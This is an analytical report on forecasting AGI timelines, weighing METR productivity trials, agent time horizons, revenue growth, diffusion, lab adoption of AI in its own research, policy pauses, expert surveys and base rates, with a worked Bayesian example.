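The ability that matters most for takeoff is helping with AI research. Researchers can measure it by comparing how people perform with and without AI. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list real tasks on projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

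The tools and the developers' habits have changed since then. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, so some declined to take part. METR, quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, says this probably made AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

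Selection can badly distort a trial. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer enters only the unaffected tasks, to avoid doing the others by hand, the trial will find that AI has no effect. Some commentators reported an 18% speed-up from METR's new data, but Bowley (2026) explains in *METR’s developer productivity research* that METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result.

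Surveys avoid this kind of selection but depend on people's impressions. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of 3x. The median increase in the value of people's work was smaller, 1.4x to 2x depending on the measure, probably because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For March 2025, respondents estimated a 1.3x increase in value, but METR's first trial, held around that time, found that AI slowed developers down. METR's own staff gave lower figures than other respondents, which is one reason to suspect the answers were too high.

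In METR's comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 on a fixed research task, every participant gets an AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without one. To find the total speed-up, though, METR would have to repeat the experiment with each new model and multiply the speed-ups together.

Companies' own records cover far more work than any trial. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were also writing code faster and running more experiments. The company expected overall progress to grow more slowly than coding speed or the number of experiments, because research has other bottlenecks.

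eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's supply of compute had risen substantially too, so nobody can tell how many of the extra experiments were due to the agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

### Passing the test and doing the work

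Even a fair test can overstate how useful an AI is. In August 2025, METR gave 18 real programming tasks from its first trial to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had each taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the agent's code passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and found none good enough to merge into the project without changes.

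The problem was smaller in more recent agents, but it remained. In a March 2026 study in METR's research notes (*Notas de investigación*), maintainers reviewed code from these agents that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, and would have rejected about half of it.

In November, OpenAI published a second report on agents in its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

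The writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue against the practice of extending METR's trend. METR has no reliable figures for the latest models, so forecasters estimate their horizons from ECI scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that such an estimate gives the best model of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. OpenAI measured a horizon of about 12 minutes on its own work, and Google measured about 9 minutes on its own, so the estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Part of this gap arises because the companies used weaker models. When Naam corrected for this, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

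These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in difficulty. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, for instance because the idea being tested doesn't work. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible and β is 0.5. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the AI has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, and the measured 80% horizon drops 16-fold. The 50% horizon only halves. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore account for much of a 33-fold gap, so the 50% figures are safer to compare.

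Still, some of the gap must be real, because the maintainers rejected so much of the agents' code that had passed the tests. METR expects horizons to vary over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different horizon lengths. So a forecaster has to say which tasks a horizon refers to, and can't assume that a 27-hour horizon on one set of tasks will hold on another.

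### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Naam's criticism implies that benchmark trends are too optimistic. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, had argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that extrapolating from present abilities makes forecasters too pessimistic. He accepts that trends work well for tasks AI can already do tolerably, but argues that most of AI's future value will come from tasks it can't yet do at all, which have no trend to extend. A 2016 table of AI's important abilities, by the researcher Andrew Ng, left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. A forecaster who extrapolated from it would have missed most of what AI was doing by 2025.

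Erdil makes the same complaint about an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of tasks that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks, with savings of about 15% on each. Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better language model, but not for the AI that will exist in a decade.

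The Remote Labor Index offers a partial test. It gives AI agents paid freelance projects, such as building web apps, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. HumanProgress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation* reports the success rate of each successive leading model. The table compares these rates with two forecasts that someone could have made from the first two. One forecast adds a fixed number of percentage points for each new leader, and the other adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success, which allows for an S-curve.

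| Leading model | Measured | Forecast in percentage points | Forecast in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at the index's release | 2.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Both forecasts are too low, and the straight-line forecast is off by more than half. This supports Erdil's argument, though the newest models also had better supporting software, and the calculation ignores the time between releases. Choosing a sensible scale removed less than half of the error. The index also started above zero, so it tests tasks that AI could already do poorly rather than those it couldn't do at all.

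The tasks that researchers can measure easily are also the ones that developers can train for, so progress on benchmarks should run ahead of progress elsewhere. A forecaster who assumes that every task improves as fast as programming benchmarks will therefore probably be too optimistic. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart implied. However, extending a low score in a straight line will probably make a forecast too pessimistic.

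Erdil instead reasons from the brain. A person learns with about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and AI developers already have that much, so they lack only the brain's learning algorithm. He takes 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP as an upper limit on the compute needed to find it, since evolution can't have used more. By 2025, developers had used perhaps 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP in total, at the high end of his range. If the compute needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 orders of magnitude between those two figures, and developers' total grows by three orders of magnitude by 2030, they have a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for doubts about the model, then argues that the true chance is well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. This method avoids anchoring on what AI can do today, but it relies on the same untested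 premise as Cotra's evolution anchor.

### What a measurement does to the forecast

In the earlier worked example, the compute needed for AGI centred on 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude. Developers had 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 2026 and effective compute grew tenfold a year, so the chance of AGI by 2030 was 45%. The forecaster could instead estimate the centre from measured abilities, assuming for illustration that AGI requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, a working year, at 80% reliability. Whitfill and colleagues found that ten times the compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold when methods stay fixed.

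If today's horizon is 26.7 hours, it has to grow 75-fold. That takes 4.2 orders of magnitude more compute and puts the centre at 10<sup>31.2</sup>, close to the forecaster's estimate. If today's horizon is 12 minutes, it has to grow 10,000-fold, which moves the centre to 10<sup>35.9</sup>.

The measurements also challenge the growth rate. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the horizon should grow 2.8-fold a year, but on METR's tasks it has recently grown about tenfold. That is what the forecaster would expect if effective compute were growing by 2.2 orders of magnitude a year instead of one. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2030 in each case, with the original spread of three orders of magnitude and the same correction for the absence of AGI so far:

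| Horizon today, at 80% | Horizon grows 2.8× a year | Horizon grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7 hours (extended from benchmarks) | 43% | 94% |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's own work) | 5% | 50% |

The 94% is based on the assumption that a pace seen mainly on programming tasks will last four more years and apply to everything an AGI must do. The 5% comes from counting every failure on OpenAI's tasks as a lack of ability, though some of those tasks may have been impossible. Neither is a good forecast, but the gap between them shows that the choice of tasks can matter more than any plausible error in the compute curve.

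OpenAI could narrow the spread by repeating its measurement on similar work. After a year, the 12 minutes should have grown to about half an hour at the slower rate or two hours at the faster one.

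## Adoption, policy, expert judgement and how to combine the evidence

A laboratory could build an AGI years before the economy changed much, or a government could stop it from building one at all. Compute curves and benchmark trends leave out both possibilities. To account for them, a forecaster has to look at how people use AI, company and government decisions, expert opinion, and history.

### Slow businesses and fast revenue

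Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

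Even where people use AI heavily, much of the gain can fail to reach customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Revenue, by contrast, has grown quickly. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extends this kind of growth until AI revenue makes up most of world output. Its December 2025 forecast starts with combined revenue of about $20 billion a year for the frontier companies, growing 4.1-fold a year, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

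Kokotajlo said then that he would treat fourfold growth in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and twofold growth or less as evidence for longer ones. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone is $68 billion annualized, more than three times the starting figure for the whole group. Its growth slowed from 144% in one quarter to 47% in the next, but 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7-fold a year.

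The forecasters give this method only a little weight, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off and nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI. The date also depends heavily on the growth rate. Revenue of $68 billion would reach $100 trillion in about five years if it grew 4.1-fold a year, but would take more than ten years if it doubled each year.

### Does diffusion limit AI's impact?

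Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and diffusion, in which organisations rearrange their work around those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and production lines.

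They expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this passage and their conclusion that regulation and safety concerns will keep diffusion slow in such work.

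The AI Futures Project replies that the main disagreement is about whether AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and become so capable that arguments based on the limits of present systems no longer apply. The project expects that it will. The loop also needs very little diffusion, because a laboratory can use AI in its own research without persuading hospitals to adopt it or waiting for regulators.

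Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a strong case for a long gap between AGI and transformative AI, but a much weaker case that AGI will arrive late. Slow diffusion could still delay AGI indirectly, since customers' payments help finance the next generation of chips. So far, revenue has grown fast enough to prevent this.

Productivity figures may also be low because AI can't yet do some of the work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Companies that hold back for this reason may adopt AI quickly once the models improve, but companies that have to reorganise first will not.

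### Adoption inside the laboratories

AI has spread much faster through AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. To measure AI's share of the research, it grades each kind of task on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

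To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grade. One reason for caution is that an AI judged how much AI had contributed.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Only two points have been published, so the date depends heavily on the curve fitted to them. A straight line from 1% to 26% in six months reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% around December 2027, while an S-curve through the same points reaches those levels in October 2026 and early 2027.

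There is less data on compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, and safety work about 6%. The 12% and the 26% measure different things in different months, but we would expect the compute figure to be lower if people still direct the largest experiments. Tadepalli's argument about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration depends on whether R&D compute grew faster after October 2025, which shares for one week can't show.

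Forecasters need these figures because nobody can work them out from public benchmarks, as Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*. They also need to convert a speed-up in labour into a speed-up in overall progress, and estimates of how to do so differ widely. Anthropic estimated that AI would double overall progress only if it helped staff about ten times as much as it then did, which Redwood Research's Greenblatt reads as a roughly 40-fold speed-up of labour. He guessed that about fivefold would be enough, and thought that the AI Futures Project's model implied about eightfold. Forecasters could therefore interpret the same disclosed eightfold speed-up as anything from a minor gain to doubled progress.

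Staff surveys are a poor substitute for measured data. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people judge their own speed-up badly.

### Decisions by companies and governments

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks is very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

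According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project's model estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic may still lose much of its lead over a rival in six weeks. The effect on the date of dangerous capabilities could be much smaller because its researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the delayed model will benefit from them. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which would slow research more directly.

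A waiting period works differently, because it stops a laboratory from using each new model in capabilities research until a fixed time has passed. Researchers then always work with an older assistant. Anthropic is trying a period of 14 days, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the industry. Lifland gives these median delays, assuming that the rule applies throughout takeoff:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
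|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The 60-to-90-day estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even then, the delay is smaller than the uncertainty in any forecast in this field.

Governments have so far controlled releases more than development. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Such controls reduce revenue and outside use, but a company may still be able to use an unreleased model for its own research. They will therefore probably delay AI's effect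 on the economy more than they delay AGI.

Amodei wants legislation that would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits on self-improvement and would let the government block internal training as well as releases. But he considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's July proposal would delay superintelligence to 2040.

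Two events make such a halt less far-fetched than it was a year ago. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that companies might have to pace AI development. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

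Regulators could also enforce a limit on compute more easily than most alternatives. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

A halt to AI training could make takeoff faster once training resumed. Kokotajlo suspects that if AGI comes late, takeoff will be extremely fast, because vast amounts of compute will have accumulated by then. If policy stops training but factories keep making chips, a forecaster should predict a later AGI date and a shorter takeoff.

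### Expert judgement

Experts' forecasts differ by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

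Laboratory leaders expect their milestones much sooner. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI could meet a minimal definition by matching a typical person at most mental work, long before it beats the top tenth of surgeons' consultants, tax lawyers and every other desk profession. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone comes this century. Someone who gives that an 80% chance reaches an overall chance of 50% only at the 62.5th percentile of their conditional distribution, which is later than the date they reported.

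Differences in definition can't fully explain why Hassabis's date is about 20 years earlier than the panel's, because he sets a high bar too. His definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

Neither group is easy to trust. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, and the 2026 panel answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Laboratory leaders see unreleased models but also gain from investors' excitement. Mowshowitz argues that outsiders should have taken the insiders' warnings more seriously, since METR's findings matched them. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate.

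Researchers' survey answers also depend on how the question is framed. In a large 2023 survey, the dates changed greatly depending on whether researchers were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites this as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the question. Expert opinion is better used to check a forecast for neglected arguments than to supply its central date.

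### Base rates

A forecaster can also ask what to expect before looking at the state of AI at all. Davidson tried this in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He treated each year since 1956, when AI research became a field, as an attempt to build AGI that might have succeeded. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next m years is

P = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

Here f is the chance we should have assigned to success in the first year. Each failure lowers the chance for the following year, because it suggests the problem is harder than it might have been.

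Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for predicting an event that has never happened, sets f at 1/2. That would have implied an even chance of AGI in the field's first year, which is absurd. Davidson instead looked at how often people had achieved other ambitious goals in science and technology. He preferred a value of about 1/300 and considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable. The formula gives these results after 70 years without AGI:

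| Chance for the first year, f | Chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% |

These figures don't account for how much effort goes into each year. Davidson therefore also counted attempts by growth in research labour and in compute, treating each 1% increase as one attempt. If compute grows fivefold in a year, that counts as about 162 attempts. After he combined the different ways of counting, his central estimate was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

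The method's weakness is that it counts 2026 as one more year without AGI, the same as 1966. It is still useful for showing how strong the other evidence must be. To move from 2.6% to 50%, a forecaster has to believe that the progress seen so far is 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. That seems defensible given AI that leads a quarter of a laboratory's research, but would have been hard to defend given the AI of 2010.

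### Combining the strands

Most of these strands of evidence depend on how fast compute keeps growing, so it helps to forecast separately for different scenarios of compute growth. The overall chance of AGI is the sum of each scenario's probability multiplied by the chance of AGI in that scenario. This separates whether developers will get the compute from what they could do with it, two questions that people often confuse.

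Within a scenario, a forecaster can combine several models, preferably by averaging their probabilities for each year rather than their median dates. If one model's median is about 2029 and another's is about 2049, averaging the medians gives about 2039, which matches neither model's forecast. Averaging the probabilities preserves both a substantial chance of AGI by the early 2030s and the prospect of a long wait if it doesn't arrive by then.

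Agreement between models means little if they share an assumption. Cotra's report, Davidson's takeoff model and GATE all take their training requirement from the brain. Several newer forecasts extend METR's time horizons. Even Davidson's base rate stops being independent evidence when he counts attempts by compute. If n models have errors of typical size s, and the correlation between any two errors is c, the typical error of their average is

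s × √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

Averaging four models that are each wrong by about six years reduces the error to about three years if their errors are independent, but only to 5.5 years if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the correlated case, adding the last three models reduces the error by only about half a year.

The last step is to allow for the chance that every model is wrong in a way nobody has thought of. One method is to give that case some probability, perhaps 20%, and use a deliberately vague forecast for it. This should usually make both very early and very late dates more likely.

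### From model output to overall judgement

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports these adjustments, which is unusual. With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032 and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, which the model doesn't treat separately. He had made a similar adjustment to the previous model, from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had when that model turned out to have errors.

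Kokotajlo's intuition was that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away. He mostly deferred to the model but made its dates one year later, moving coding from 2029 to 2030. He also widened the range at both ends, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

He preferred, on theoretical grounds, to assume that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, but he also ran the model without that assumption. It then predicted coding automation five years later, in 2034. But a plain exponential trend gave 2030 if the horizon kept doubling every four months, as it recently had. Revenue growth pointed to the early 2030s, and he had private information that favoured shorter timelines.

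Both men thought that caution meant later dates. The evidence of 2026 then led the whole group to move its dates earlier, and by November all of its forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Nobody yet knows whether they were right to move, but the episode shows that a model's unknown errors don't necessarily make its forecasts too early. Kokotajlo's wider range was a safer response to such errors than the shift to later years.

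### A worked example

The following example estimates the chance of AGI by 2030 in three scenarios. In the first, effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. In the second, it grows 3.2-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. In the third, policy freezes physical compute, and effective compute grows 1.5-fold a year through better methods alone. The weights are illustrative.

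The first model is the threshold distribution from earlier in the report, centred on 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. The second extrapolates from measured time horizons, giving equal weight to the 26.7-hour starting point from benchmarks and the 12-minute one from OpenAI's own work.

| Scenario | Weight | Threshold model | Time-horizon model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues | 50% | 45% | 72% | 58% |
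| Compute growth slows | 40% | 18% | 28% | 23% |
| Policy halts compute growth | 10% | 5% | 2% | 4% |

The weighted average of these figures gives an overall chance of 39%. The two models use the same spread and estimate of today's effective compute, so their rough agreement is no reason for extra confidence. If the forecaster assigns a 20% weight to unknown errors and uses a 10% chance of AGI in that case, the overall chance falls to 33%.

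New observations change the weights by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by how likely the observation was in that scenario and then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose the leading laboratories' compute has an 80% chance of at least tripling in 2027 if growth continues, 30% if it slows and 5% if policy halts it. Suppose also that a binding international cap on R&D compute has a 1%, 3% and 90% chance of appearing in the same three scenarios. Before any allowance for unknown errors, the results are:

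| Observation in 2027 | Continues | Slows | Halted | Chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 40% | 10% | 39% |
| Compute at least triples | 76% | 23% | 1% | 50% |
| Compute grows less | 21% | 59% | 20% | 27% |
| Governments agree a binding cap | 5% | 11% | 84% | 8% |
| No cap | 55% | 43% | 1% | 42% |

A binding cap would shift the weights by far the most, but it is only 11% likely under these assumptions. The growth of the laboratories' compute is more useful to watch, because either result moves the forecast by 11 or 12 points. A voluntary delay of six weeks would barely change the weights, since a company might announce one in any of the three scenarios.

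Better measurements of ability would change the forecast about as much as a year of compute figures. The overall chance would fall from 39% to 29% if further tests showed that the 12-minute horizon was the right starting point for an AGI's work, and rise to 49% if they favoured the 26.7-hour horizon.
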